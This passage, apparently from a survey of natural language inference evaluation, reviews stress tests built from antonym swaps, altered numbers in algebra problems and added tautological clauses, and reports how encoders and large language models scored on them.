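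| 50–99 | 97.5 |
| 100 or more | 98.5 |

Naik and colleagues found the same tendency in their own test. Of the antonym pairs that were easy for the models, 89.8% had appeared as contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the hard ones. A pair's odds of being easy were about 6.6 times as high if it had appeared there. But a pair's presence in the training data did not guarantee success, since more than half of the hard pairs had appeared too.

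These figures are correlations, and common words may be easier for other reasons. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly by reversing pairs. They took antonyms from contradictions in the SNLI training data and built sentence pairs that differed only in those words, such as "A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A soccer game occurring at sunrise". Naik and colleagues used the same format, but here ESIM and Decomposable Attention both scored about 95%. A third model, which encodes the premise and then starts reading the hypothesis from that encoding, scored 51%. Some models can therefore handle sentences that share almost all their words, at least when the antonyms are familiar.

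The researchers then swapped the antonyms, so that "sunrise" was in the premise and "sunset" in the hypothesis. Contradiction works in both directions, so the label stayed the same. Overall accuracy stayed at about 93% for ESIM and Decomposable Attention. But on the 40 pairs whose new order never occurred in the training data, accuracy fell to 57.5% for ESIM and 50% for Decomposable Attention. With only 40 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, but the drop was more than twice that. Most swapped pairs had occurred in both orders in the training data, and a model that gave each word pair its most frequent training label would have scored 89%.

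The models had no such trouble with general and specific terms, such as "bridge" and "footbridge". When Sanchez Carmona and colleagues swapped these within the original SNLI sentences, ESIM got 69% of the pairs in an unseen order right, slightly more than the 65% it got on all swapped pairs. They suggest that word vectors contain usable information about which of two terms is more general, but much less about which terms are opposites.

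### Later models and later versions

Models pretrained on large amounts of text overcame much of this weakness. Gupta and colleagues found that models of several types and sizes did well on the test set by Glockner and colleagues. The best fine-tuned model scored 97.9%, which is higher than the estimated human score and about ten points higher than a model would score by always answering "contradiction".

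Results for prompted models are harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, eight worked examples instead of fine-tuning it. It scored 77.8% on the same set, which is higher than its accuracy of about 60% on ordinary benchmark pairs but lower than a model would score by always answering "contradiction".

TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language-processing models, includes a version of Naik and colleagues' antonym swap. In its documentation's example, the premise is "This book is my favorite" and the hypothesis is "I hate this book". These sentences share little besides "this book", so a model that relies on word overlap would be less likely to answer "entailment".

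Large language models still make some errors of this kind. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that when researchers swapped the two sentences of contradictions from mathematical texts, the models' judgments were inconsistent in about a tenth of cases. According to the paper, the people who annotated SICK were less consistent.

In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) used a database of word relations to give language models information about how words in the premise related to words in the hypothesis. They grouped the relations by whether they support entailment. Replacing "dog" with the more general "animal" supports it, whereas replacing a word with its antonym, or with a different thing of the same kind, such as "dog" with "cat", counts against it. This information raised accuracy by about 10% for some models, mainly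 on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. The models may have lacked the information, or they may have had it but not used it until the prompt identified the relevant words.

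## Changing the numbers in algebra problems

The second competence test concerns numbers. Like the antonym test, it makes a hypothesis by changing a small part of a premise, but its premises come from mathematics exercises instead of MultiNLI. The three labels are equally common, so a model that always gives the same label scores 33.3%.

### From exercises to premises

Naik and colleagues took their sentences from AQuA-RAT, a collection of about 100,000 algebra word problems with written-out solutions. Many of these problems involve probability, geometry or proofs, which would have tested far more than an understanding of quantities. The researchers therefore dropped problems without a numerical answer and problems with solutions longer than three sentences. They split the rest into single sentences and kept the roughly 40,000 that contained a number.

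They then kept only sentences that named a person, place or organisation, because the others were mostly about abstract matters. This step would remove a sentence like "The sum of two numbers is 25", but it kept "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags". The roughly 2,500 remaining sentences became the premises. A model only had to compare the numbers in two sentences, without calculating anything, because the question at the end of each exercise had been removed.

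### The rules for making hypotheses

The program makes one pair per label from each premise.

For an entailed hypothesis, the procedure changes a randomly chosen number in the premise, then puts "less than" in front if the new number is higher or "more than" if it is lower. For a contradictory hypothesis, it either changes a number and adds nothing, or keeps the number and puts "less than" or "more than" in front, with equal probability. For a neutral pair, it swaps the two sentences of the entailed pair.

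The table shows these rules applied to the sentence about cement, without the part about the bags. The entailed pair comes from Naik and colleagues.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has less than 750 pounds |
| Contradiction (number changed) | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has 750 pounds |
| Contradiction (phrase added) | Tim has 350 pounds | Tim has more than 350 pounds |
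| Neutral | Tim has less than 750 pounds | Tim has 350 pounds |

Let *x* be the amount of cement. Then *x* = 350 implies *x* < 750. The reverse does not hold, because an amount below 750 need not be 350, so swapping the premise and hypothesis gives a neutral pair.

The contradictions depend on reading "350 pounds" as exactly 350 pounds. A reader who takes numbers to mean "at least" would not see a contradiction, since a man with 350 pounds of cement also has, in a sense, 250 pounds of it. When a sentence has several numbers, the program may pick the size of a bag instead of the total, and it is hard to tell what the resulting sentence means, as in "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and less than 75 pound bags".

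### What people and models did with the pairs

Such cases were apparently uncommon. Annotators who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the labels and considered 98% of the pairs trivial for a person.

The six encoders scored between 21.2 and 31.3%, below the 33.3% that a model would score by always giving the same answer. Nie and Bansal's encoder did worst, and the plain recurrent baseline did best. Of the errors the models shared, 78.3% were false predictions of entailment. The two sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so these errors seem to come from the same bias that lowered the scores on antonyms. The encoders must also have missed some of the entailed pairs, because getting all of those right would have been enough to score 33.3%.

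Naik and colleagues concluded that the models could not reason about numbers or about phrases such as "more than". The score of Balazs and colleagues' encoder supports this conclusion. That encoder cannot distinguish one number from another, yet it scored within about a point of the best, so the other encoders gained very little from being able to do so. But if word overlap alone is enough to make a model answer "entailment", its score is weak evidence of how well it could use the numbers.

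### Labeling the pairs without reading the numbers

Liu and colleagues found that a few rules can label 82% of the pairs correctly without using any numbers. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the label is contradiction. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, the label is neutral. In all other cases the label is entailment. The table shows their count of the 7,596 pairs.

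| Where the phrase occurs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Answer by rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 0 | 0 | 1,235 | Contradiction | 1,235 |
| In the hypothesis | 66 | 2,532 | 66 | Neutral | 2,532 |
| Only in the premise | 2,466 | 0 | 1,231 | Entailment | 2,466 |

The total is 1,235 + 2,532 + 2,466 = 6,233. (Their appendix once prints the last of these figures as 2,446, but only 2,466 gives the published total.)

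This pattern comes from how the program makes the pairs. Every entailed pair contains an added phrase, and so does every neutral pair, because it is an entailed pair with the sentences swapped. A pair without the phrase can therefore only be a contradiction. The swap also moves the phrase from one sentence to the other, which separates neutral pairs from entailed ones. Even a program given only the hypotheses would get 4,998 pairs right, or 66%, by answering "neutral" when the phrase is there and "entailment" when it isn't.

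Most of the remaining errors are the 1,231 contradictions in the bottom row. The program should have made these by adding a phrase and leaving the number alone, whereas it always changes the number in an entailed pair. If the program followed its published rules exactly, a further rule of answering "contradiction" whenever both sentences contain the same numbers would raise the score to about 98%. None of these rules for answering requires working out which of two numbers is larger. The pair that would require it, "Tim has 350 pounds" with "Tim has less than 250 pounds", never occurs in the test.

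This pattern doesn't explain the low scores of 2018, because the encoders had trained only on MultiNLI and couldn't have learned it. But it makes a high score harder to interpret, particularly for a model that has seen some of these pairs in training. Liu and colleagues looked for the pattern because their models had improved implausibly fast after a little training on the test.

### A conflict over the order of the sentences

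The published rules put the phrase in the hypothesis of an entailed pair and in the premise of a neutral one, but Liu and colleagues report the reverse in their count. However, the example they reprint, about Tim's cement, has "less than" in the hypothesis, as the rules require.

Swapping the premise and hypothesis in the count makes all the figures agree with the rules. The 66 odd cases are then source sentences that already contained "more than" or "less than". So someone probably swapped the two sentences, either in the appendix or in the data file that Liu and colleagues used.

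Swapping the premise and hypothesis would be harmless if it happened only in the appendix, but in the file it would make two thirds of the labels wrong, because "Tim has less than 750 pounds" would then supposedly entail "Tim has 350 pounds". The annotators who upheld 91% of the labels cannot have been looking at such a file, but the error could have been introduced later. It would be easy to overlook, because the original files call the two columns "sentence1" and "sentence2", as shown by the code that pietrolesci published with the Hugging Face copy. It is unresolved which account describes the released file. The 82% figure holds either way, because the rules work equally well with the premise and hypothesis swapped.

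### Quantities in news and headlines

Numbers caused few of the errors on MultiNLI, but they may matter more outside the benchmark. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) found that numerical discrepancies accounted for 29% of the contradictions they collected from Wikipedia and Google News. Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) cite this figure as one reason for building *EQUATE*, a broader test of quantitative reasoning. One of its five sets is the stress test itself, which they included as a basic check on whether a model can handle phrases like "more than".

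Three of the sets use naturally occurring text. RTE-Quant contains pairs from the early textual entailment contests, taken from a collection for "quantity entailment". Roy, Vieira and Roth introduced this task in *Reasoning about Quantities in Natural Language* to study what quantities contribute to inference. NewsNLI pairs sentences from CNN articles with sentences from their summaries, and RedditNLI pairs similar headlines from Reddit's economics forum.

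Many of these pairs require both arithmetic and an understanding of the words. In one, the premise is that Dewhurst had 48% of the vote with 99.6% of precincts counted, and the hypothesis is that he fails to get 50%. The reader has to see that the uncounted precincts could not make up the difference. If all precincts were the same size and every remaining vote went to Dewhurst, he would finish with 0.996 × 48 + 0.4, or about 48.2%. In another, police charge Emmanuel Miller, 16, and Zachary Watson, 17, as adults, and the hypothesis mentions "two teen suspects". The reader has to recognize the numbers as ages, infer that both people are teenagers and count them.

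The fifth set, AwpNLI, comes from arithmetic exercises and does require calculation. If Gary had 73 dollars and spent 55 on a pet snake, the entailed hypothesis is that he has 18 left. The program creates the contradictory hypothesis by replacing the right answer with a wrong number close to it.

Ravichander and colleagues tested nine models trained on MultiNLI, including several of the encoders from 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them and for Q-REAS, a program the researchers wrote for comparison. GPT and BERT are early pretrained language models. RTE-Quant, NewsNLI and AwpNLI have only two labels.

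| Test set | Pairs | Most frequent label | Nie and Bansal's encoder | ESIM | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-Quant | 166 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| NewsNLI | 968 | 50.7 | 65.1 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | 250 | 58.4 | 49.2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Stress test | 7,500 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 21.8 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| AwpNLI | 722 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |

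Averaged over the five sets, the nine models scored from 5.5 points below to 5.8 points above what always choosing the most frequent label would score. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned to reason with quantities. Results varied clearly by set, however. All nine models beat this baseline on NewsNLI, by between 5 and 22 points, but none did on RedditNLI. On AwpNLI, where only the arithmetic distinguishes a true hypothesis from a false one, no model got more than 50.7% right.

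The scores on RTE-Quant are less reliable because the set has only 166 pairs, which gives them a margin of error of almost 8 points. Scores below chance also seem to vary from one training run to the next. Nie and Bansal's encoder got 28.4% on the stress test here, compared with 21.2% in the 2018 study.

To test whether the models had used the numbers to get their good results on NewsNLI, Ravichander and colleagues took about 200 entailed pairs with a quantity in both sentences and changed the quantity in the hypothesis. For example, they changed "took the lives of 79 people" to 80 people, which contradicts a premise with 79 fatalities. GPT labeled 72% of the original pairs correctly but only 51% of the altered ones. Over 40% of its errors on the altered pairs were "neutral" answers, so it had sometimes detected that the sentences no longer matched. Its other errors were presumably "entailment"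 answers.

### A program that compares ranges

Q-REAS involves no training on NLI examples. It works in four steps.

The method first finds each quantity in the two sentences and records its value, its unit and other details, such as the verb it goes with. It stores every value as a range. An exact number is a range of a single point, "fewer than 10 apples" becomes [−∞, 10], and words such as "roughly" widen the range by 2% in each direction.

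Next it identifies which quantities can be compared. It does not compare seven American soldiers with four Iraqi policemen, for example, because they are different kinds of thing. It treats two units as compatible if they are the same word, or if WordNet links them as synonyms or as a general and a specific term. It can also match a job or a nationality with a word for a person.

In the third step, Q-REAS tries to derive each quantity in the hypothesis from those in the premise. For example, given the premise "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" and the hypothesis "I have two apples", it finds the equation 3 − 1 = 2. The number of possible equations grows very quickly with the number of quantities, so Q-REAS uses integer linear programming, a method for finding whole-number solutions under constraints, to exclude equations that are ill-formed or mix incompatible units.

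Finally, it chooses the label "entailment" if it has found support for every quantity in the hypothesis, "contradiction" only if two quantities have the same value but conflicting descriptions, and "neutral" otherwise.

On the stress test, Q-REAS gets the entailed pair about the cement right because 350 lies within [−∞, 750]. When the sentences are swapped, it finds no support for 350 and correctly answers "neutral". It has trouble with contradictions. For "Tim has 750 pounds", it again finds no support and answers "neutral". For "Tim has less than 350 pounds", it likely answers "entailment", because its ranges include their endpoints. A program that got every entailed and neutral pair right and every contradiction wrong would score 66.7%, close to Q-REAS's 63.3%. So although Q-REAS scored far higher than the neural models, it probably recognized hardly any of the contradictions.

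The score also suggests that the premises and hypotheses weren't exchanged in EQUATE's version of the test, because if they had been, Q-REAS would have got almost everything wrong. That version therefore seems to follow the 2018 rules, although this doesn't show which version Liu and colleagues had.

Q-REAS got 98.1% of the altered news pairs right, and 75% of the originals. The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the program does not answer "entailment" when it cannot account for a number, and the altered pairs each contain a number that was deliberately changed. On ordinary text it did no better than several of the encoders. "Two people were injured in the attack" and "Two people perpetrated the attack" both mention two people, and Q-REAS cannot tell that they are different people. It also cannot work out that six nests are three more than three birds, because it does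 not combine numbers of birds with numbers of nests. Ravichander and colleagues recommend systems that use a neural model to interpret wording and a program to handle numbers.

### A larger test of basic numeracy

Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, considered reusing the 2018 stress test but decided against it. They objected that all its neutral pairs are reversed entailed pairs, which gives away the label, and that many premises contain several numbers but the program changes only one, which makes most of the resulting hypotheses ambiguous. The 2018 annotators agreed with most of the labels, so perhaps the intended reading was usually easy to guess.

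The new benchmark has 18,243 pairs in its main part, and another 10,250 for closer analysis. It covers three skills.

The researchers converted arithmetic word problems into NLI pairs by having ChatGPT turn each question and its answer into a statement, which they then checked. For example, "Sam had 9 dimes in his bank and his dad gave him 7 dimes" entails "Sam has 16 dimes now". The neutral pairs come from versions of the problems that leave out a necessary fact, so that Sam's dad gives him "more dimes" instead of 7. This method produces sounder neutral pairs than swapping sentences, because the model has to detect that a fact is missing.

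To test comparison, one set of 9,120 pairs uses "more than" and "less than" as the stress test does, and in a smaller set the task is to tell which of two people or things has more. The last skill, which the researchers call normalization, is recognizing the same quantity in a different form. For example, "16 shirts" means the same as "sixteen shirts" and 40 mm equals 4 cm, but 285 kilograms does not equal 285 grams.

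The wording of the pairs with "more than" and "less than" still partly reveals the label. Mahendra and colleagues also began by swapping the sentences in entailed pairs to get neutral ones, but they then added variants with other numbers, without the phrase, or with "not" in front of it. Each pattern listed in their appendix occurs with only two of the three labels. For instance, a pair whose premise contains no such phrase is never neutral. A program that looked only at the pattern and always gave the more common of its two labels would therefore get at least half the pairs right, while always giving the most frequent label overall would score 41%. This leak is much smaller than the one in the 2018 test, but it means a score of 50% on these pairs is no evidence of numeracy.

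### What 49 models scored

The 49 models fall into three groups: smaller models fine-tuned on NLI data, general language models with up to 12 billion parameters, and language models specialized in mathematics. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them in percent. Its first row gives the score for always choosing the most frequent label.

| Model | Arithmetic | "More than", "less than" | Which has more | Digits and words | Units |
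|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 42.3 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (fine-tuned on NLI) | 45.1 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 97.3 | 88.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 44.0 | 66.7 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 84.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.1 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 88.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5 | 57.6 | 72.2 | 93.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.9 | 63.1 | 72.9 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 48.1 | 47.2 | 56.1 | 96.2 | 78.3 |
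| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 56.7 | 38.1 | 53.5 | 92.2 | 79.7 |

The large language models were clearly better than the fine-tuned ones only at arithmetic. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model, was barely better at arithmetic than always choosing the most frequent label, but it had the highest score in the table for "more than" and "less than". Specialization in mathematics improved both Qwen's and DeepSeek's models at arithmetic, but it made DeepSeek's worse with "more than" and "less than". Its score there was 38.1%, lower than always giving the same answer would achieve.

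Nearly all the models had trouble with neutral pairs, in which the premise contains too little information to decide. Qwen2.5-Math correctly labeled 78% of the entailed arithmetic pairs and 71% of the contradictory ones, but only 0.1% of the neutral ones. Gemma-2 got 75% of the neutral pairs right, which is why it has the highest overall accuracy for arithmetic. But Qwen2.5-Math did better on the pairs that can be settled by calculation, with about 74% correct to Gemma-2's 63%, so overall accuracy ranks the two models in the wrong order for calculation ability.

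Results were similar for "more than" and "less than". DeBERTa-v3 correctly identified 35% of the neutral pairs, the most of any model in the detailed results, and Llama-3.1-8B identified none. Many of these pairs have the same form as the stress test's neutral pairs, with an open range in the premise and an exact number in the hypothesis. A model that answers "true" or "false" whenever the two sentences mention comparable numbers will get all such pairs wrong.

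The wording of the question may explain part of the models' difficulty. The researchers gave the language models the premise and asked whether the hypothesis was true, allowing the answers "True", "False" and "Maybe". They chose this prompt from three candidates by testing them on one model, Llama-2, with a sample of the arithmetic pairs. A model trained to solve mathematics problems was probably trained on few exercises whose right answer is "Maybe". The researchers also gave no worked examples and did not ask the models to reason in writing before answering. For these reasons, and because the models are small by the standards of 2026, the scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

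### Wording, size and irrelevant numbers

Mahendra and colleagues used their additional pairs to test whether the numbers or the words around them made a problem hard. They removed the numbers from 500 arithmetic pairs to make templates, generated 500 equations, and combined each template with ten equations and each equation with ten templates. For example, a template about adding dimes becomes an entailed pair when filled with 9 + 7 = 16 and a contradiction when filled with a subtraction.

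Accuracy varied more between templates than between equations, so the wording mattered more than the particular numbers. With some templates, a model gave the same answer for all ten equations, and that answer was usually wrong. These templates were mostly neutral, which fits how rarely the models answered "Maybe" in general.

F1 scores generally declined as the numbers in the equations grew from under a hundred to the tens of thousands, though DeBERTa-v3 was an exception with large numbers. DeBERTa-v3 got 69% of additions right and 31% of divisions, whereas Qwen2.5-Math did slightly better on divisions than on additions. Irrelevant numbers also caused errors. For example, if Sally has 9 orange balloons and 4 blue ones and finds 2 more orange ones, a model has to leave out the blue ones to conclude that she has 11 orange balloons.

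Changing digits to words made little difference to the scores in arithmetic and comparison. Scores for matching digits and words were also high. Both results suggest that errors seldom came from failing to recognize a number.

The labels in this benchmark also depend on reading numbers as exact. In an example from Mahendra and colleagues, Charles traveled for three hours. Some people would say this contradicts "Charles traveled for 2 hours", while others would say that anyone who travels for three hours has also traveled for two. The researchers adopted the first view for their normalization pairs and left out sentences with estimates or phrases like "more than", where a different number may not produce a contradiction.

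The Indian dataset *IndNumNLI* uses official statistics, including the 2011 census and a yearbook on road transport. Its 92 pairs require a model to check sums, percentages, ratios and thresholds. They also include claims about causes or other years that cannot be settled from the figures. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the dataset could reveal a serious weakness in a model but not distinguish between two models of similar ability.

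## Adding clauses that are always true

For the three distraction tests, Naik and colleagues add a clause such as "and true is true" to one of the two sentences in each MultiNLI pair. Such a clause is a tautology, a statement that is true in every possible situation.

### Why the label stays the same

Let *p* be the premise, *h* the hypothesis and *T* a tautology, and let *p* ⇒ *h* mean that *h* is true in every situation where *p* is true. Since *T* is never false, *p* ∧ *T* ("*p* and *T*") is true exactly when *p* is, and *h* ∧ *T* is true exactly when *h* is. Adding *T* to the premise or the hypothesis therefore doesn't change whether *p* ⇒ *h* holds.

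| Label | Original pair | Clause on the premise | Clause on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | *p* ⇒ *h* | (*p* ∧ *T*) ⇒ *h* | *p* ⇒ (*h* ∧ *T*) |
| Contradiction | *p* ⇒ ¬*h* | (*p* ∧ *T*) ⇒ ¬*h* | *p* ⇒ ¬(*h* ∧ *T*) |
| Neutral | neither holds | neither holds | neither holds |

Only contradiction with the clause added to the hypothesis takes an extra step. Denying "*h* and *T*" means that at least one of them is false, or ¬*h* ∨ ¬*T*. Since *T* is always true, *h* must be false (¬*h*).

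For contradiction, Naik and colleagues repeat the entailment formula, which should have ¬*h* in place of *h*, as in the table. The error doesn't affect the test sets, because the program only appends the clause and copies the label.

The clause has to be a tautology mainly because of the hypothesis. Adding an unrelated statement to the premise usually doesn't change the correct label, but the premise would have to support any ordinary statement added to the hypothesis. A tautology doesn't need that support because it is always true.

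In ordinary sentences, the "and" may attach to only part of what comes before it. This is harmless after "or" or "if", because adding a tautology to any part of such a sentence doesn't change that part's truth value. It can matter after a verb like "said". In "Thorn said the train was late and true is true", the last clause could be part of what Thorn said, in which case a premise that reports only the remark about the train would not strictly entail the sentence. Most readers would probably overlook this possibility.

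### One pair in three versions

The word overlap and negation tests change the hypothesis, and the length mismatch test changes the premise. The table shows all three versions of an example from Naik and colleagues. The original premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and in each version the premise entails the hypothesis.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
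| Original | the sentence quoted above | The country's history has been turbulent |
| Word overlap | as in the original | The country's history has been turbulent and true is true |
| Negation | as in the original | The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true |
| Length mismatch | the original, followed by "and true is true" five times | as in the original |

Four of the six words in the original hypothesis (67%) also occur in the premise, if "country's" counts as "country". The added clause lowers this share to 40% in the word overlap version and 36% in the negation version. In the length mismatch version it stays at 67%, but the share of the premise's words that occur in the hypothesis falls from 40% (4 of 10) to 13% (4 of 30).

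The score for a tautology *a* is

Adv(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*p*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *a*) = *c*ᵢ],

where *D* is the test set, *f* gives the model's label for a pair with *a* added, and *c*ᵢ is the original gold label. The bracket counts 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't, so this is ordinary accuracy on the altered pairs.

Each test uses the same clause for every pair and every model, whereas Jia and Liang's harshest procedure kept the most damaging sentence it could find. Another clause might therefore lower the scores further. The scores also depend on the clause, since a model that Naik and colleagues retrained to ignore one tautology still failed on another.

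The drop from the original score can understate how many answers changed, because an added clause can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. A model whose score falls from 74.2% to 39.5% must have changed its answer on at least 34.7% of the pairs, and may have changed it on many more.

### The scores in 2018

The table gives accuracy on the matched sets in percent, with the change from the original score in brackets. Results on the mismatched sets were similar.

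| Encoder | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 74.2 | 47.2 (−27.0) | 39.5 (−34.7) | 48.2 (−26.0) |
| Chen and colleagues | 73.7 | 58.3 (−15.4) | 52.4 (−21.3) | 63.7 (−10.0) |
| Balazs and colleagues | 71.3 | 53.7 (−17.6) | 49.5 (−21.8) | 48.6 (−22.7) |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 50.0 (−20.3) | 46.8 (−23.5) | 58.7 (−11.6) |
| Recurrent baseline | 70.2 | 57.0 (−13.2) | 51.4 (−18.8) | 49.7 (−20.5) |
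| Sum of word vectors | 63.5 | 53.6 (−9.9) | 43.7 (−19.8) | 48.0 (−15.5) |
| Average | 70.5 | 53.3 (−17.2) | 47.2 (−23.3) | 52.8 (−17.7) |

Every model scored lower on every test than on the benchmark. Nie and Bansal's encoder had the highest benchmark score and the largest drop on all three tests, and on the negation set it was about six points better than random guessing. The plain recurrent baseline scored four points lower than the encoder on the benchmark but higher on all three tests.

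Chen and colleagues' model did best throughout. Naik and colleagues suggest that its gated attention, which weights some words more than others, helps it disregard the added words. But the model also builds word vectors from letters and combines several trained networks, so the scores can't show which of these features helped.

The way an encoder condenses a sentence into one vector may also matter. The recurrent baseline averages all the words, and in the example the repeated clause makes up 20 of the premise's 30 words, so it would dominate the average. InferSent keeps only the largest value in each dimension, and five copies of a clause probably raise those values little more than one copy does. InferSent lost much less than the baseline on the length test, although it lost more on the other two. But Nie and Bansal's encoder also keeps the largest values, and it lost 26 points on the length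 test, so the method of condensing is at best part of the explanation.

### A shift towards "neutral"

Naik and colleagues also measured what share of each model's errors were false neutrals, meaning the model answered "neutral" when the correct label was entailment or contradiction. This share was higher for all six models on both the word overlap and length mismatch sets than on the original pairs. For InferSent, it rose from 34.7% on the original pairs to 86.3% on the word overlap set.

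Because the models also made more errors overall, the figures below show both kinds of error as a percentage of all pairs. They are calculated from the published shares and accuracies for the matched word overlap set.

| Encoder | False neutrals, original | False neutrals, word overlap | Other errors, original | Other errors, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal | 9 | 23 | 17 | 30 |
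| Chen and colleagues | 9 | 35 | 18 | 6 |
| Balazs and colleagues | 11 | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| InferSent | 10 | 43 | 19 | 7 |
| Recurrent baseline | 11 | 36 | 18 | 7 |
| Sum of word vectors | 12 | 35 | 24 | 12 |

Five of the six models made three to four times as many false neutral errors as before, and fewer errors of other kinds, because they had become much more likely to answer "neutral". Naik and colleagues conclude that the models treat shared words as a strong sign of entailment and answer "neutral" when there are too few.

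Nie and Bansal's encoder, whose mistakes inspired the tests, is the exception. Its false neutrals also increased, but its other errors nearly doubled. Lost overlap may explain the increase in false neutrals, but not the increase in other errors.

The neutral answers may have another cause. Gururangan and colleagues found that crowdworkers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail or a purpose. A hypothesis with an extra clause resembles these, so the models may have labeled it neutral for that reason. An added clause also always lowers the overlap, so the scores can't separate the two explanations.

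### Names that don't fit the tests

Naik and colleagues designed the negation test to exploit the models' tendency to answer "contradiction" for sentences containing words like "not". If this tendency caused the low scores, the models should have mislabeled more entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions than they did on the original set. Naik and colleagues found no such increase, but every model wrongly labeled more pairs neutral. They therefore attribute the drop mainly to the clause's extra words and the resulting loss of overlap between premise and hypothesis.

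The word overlap set supports this because it works as a control. Its clause has the same form but no "not", and it lowered the models' scores by 17.2 points on average, compared with 23.3 for the negated clause. The word "not" therefore accounts for at most about 6 points of the drop, and possibly less, because the negated clause is also one word longer.

This does not rule out an effect of "not" on individual answers. The loss of overlap could have pushed some pairs towards "neutral" while "not" pushed others towards "contradiction", so that the number of false contradictions stayed about the same. Comparing false contradictions on the negation set with those on the word overlap set would help detect this, since the two sets differ only in the wording of the added clause.

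The name of the word overlap test is misleading in a different way. In the error analysis, the main source of mistakes was high overlap, but this test lowers overlap, so it can only reveal the opposite mistake of answering "neutral" when the sentences share few words. The antonym and number tests come closer to testing for mistakes caused by high overlap, as does HANS, a later test set designed for that purpose.

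The length mismatch test makes the premise much longer than the hypothesis. But it also lowers the share of the premise's words that occur in the hypothesis, and it repeats one phrase five times, which ordinary long sentences don't do. A model could fail for any of these reasons. All three tests measure how much irrelevant words change a model's answers.

### Repeating the clause

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) tested some of these factors separately in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. They fine-tuned three pretrained language models on MultiNLI, then added "and true is true" one to five times to either the premise or the hypothesis. They report detailed results only for XLNet and describe the other two models' results as similar.

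Adding one copy of the always-true clause to the hypothesis lowered XLNet's accuracy by 18 points, from 89.2% to 71.0%. More copies lowered it less, and with five, accuracy was almost back to its original level. Adding five copies to the premise instead lowered accuracy by only 2 points.

Reduced word overlap cannot explain this result. In the example about the turbulent history, 40% of the hypothesis's words would occur in the premise with one copy of the clause, and 15% with five. If low overlap caused the errors, accuracy should have kept falling as the researchers added copies. The same argument applies to the length of the hypothesis. Aspillaga and colleagues therefore conclude that low overlap by itself does little to reduce these models' accuracy.

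XLNet may instead have learned that a premise has to support every part of a hypothesis. It could then treat a single "true is true" as another claim that needs support, even though it is always true, and answer "neutral" because the premise doesn't include it. Five copies in a row would look more like noise than a claim. Extra material in a premise usually doesn't change the correct answer, which would explain why adding clauses there had so little effect.

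On the negation set, this explanation fits the errors of XLNet and BERT, which mostly mistook entailment for neutral. But RoBERTa mostly made the opposite error, answering "entailment" for neutral pairs, which the explanation does not predict. Aspillaga and colleagues also inspected the models' attention weights, which show how strongly each word draws on the others, and found nothing unusual.

They did find the models vulnerable to negation words. Adding the negated clause lowered XLNet's score by 29 points, while adding one copy of "and true is true" lowered it by 18. As with the 2018 encoders, most of the loss occurred even without the word "not".

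### The same clauses and large language models

Large language models prompted to do the task make similar errors. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added a clause with a negation to each hypothesis in a balanced sample of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent with four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Original pairs | With a negated clause | Change |
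|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.6 | 54.3 | −31.3 |
| With worked examples | 83.9 | 49.7 | −34.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 81.3 | 58.3 | −23.0 |
| Worked examples and reasoning | 83.0 | 67.3 | −15.7 |

Writing out the reasoning before answering reduced the loss, and by more than half when the prompt also contained worked examples. Worked examples without reasoning did not help.

Unlike the encoders, GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often on the altered pairs. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model associates negation words with that label. But the clauses themselves may explain part of the increase. The program chose at random from six, including "and false is not true", "and green is not red", "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change". The last two are not tautologies, and many people would say the last one is false.

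One third of the pairs received one of two debatable clauses, and two thirds of those pairs were not contradictions to begin with. A reader who considered both clauses false could therefore defend the answer "contradiction" for about 22% of all pairs. GPT-4 lost 31 points with the simplest prompt, so the debatable clauses can't explain its whole loss, but they could explain much of the increase in "contradiction" answers.

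In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues added five copies of a clause such as "red is red" to the start or end of the premise or hypothesis. GPT-4 scored 79.7% with the copies at the end of the premise and 71.2% with them at the end of the hypothesis. These scores appear to come from the step-by-step prompt, with which it got 81.3% of the original pairs right. Additions at the end of the premise hardly affected GPT-4 or XLNet, but GPT-4, unlike XLNet, lost about 10 points when the five copies were at the end of the hypothesis.

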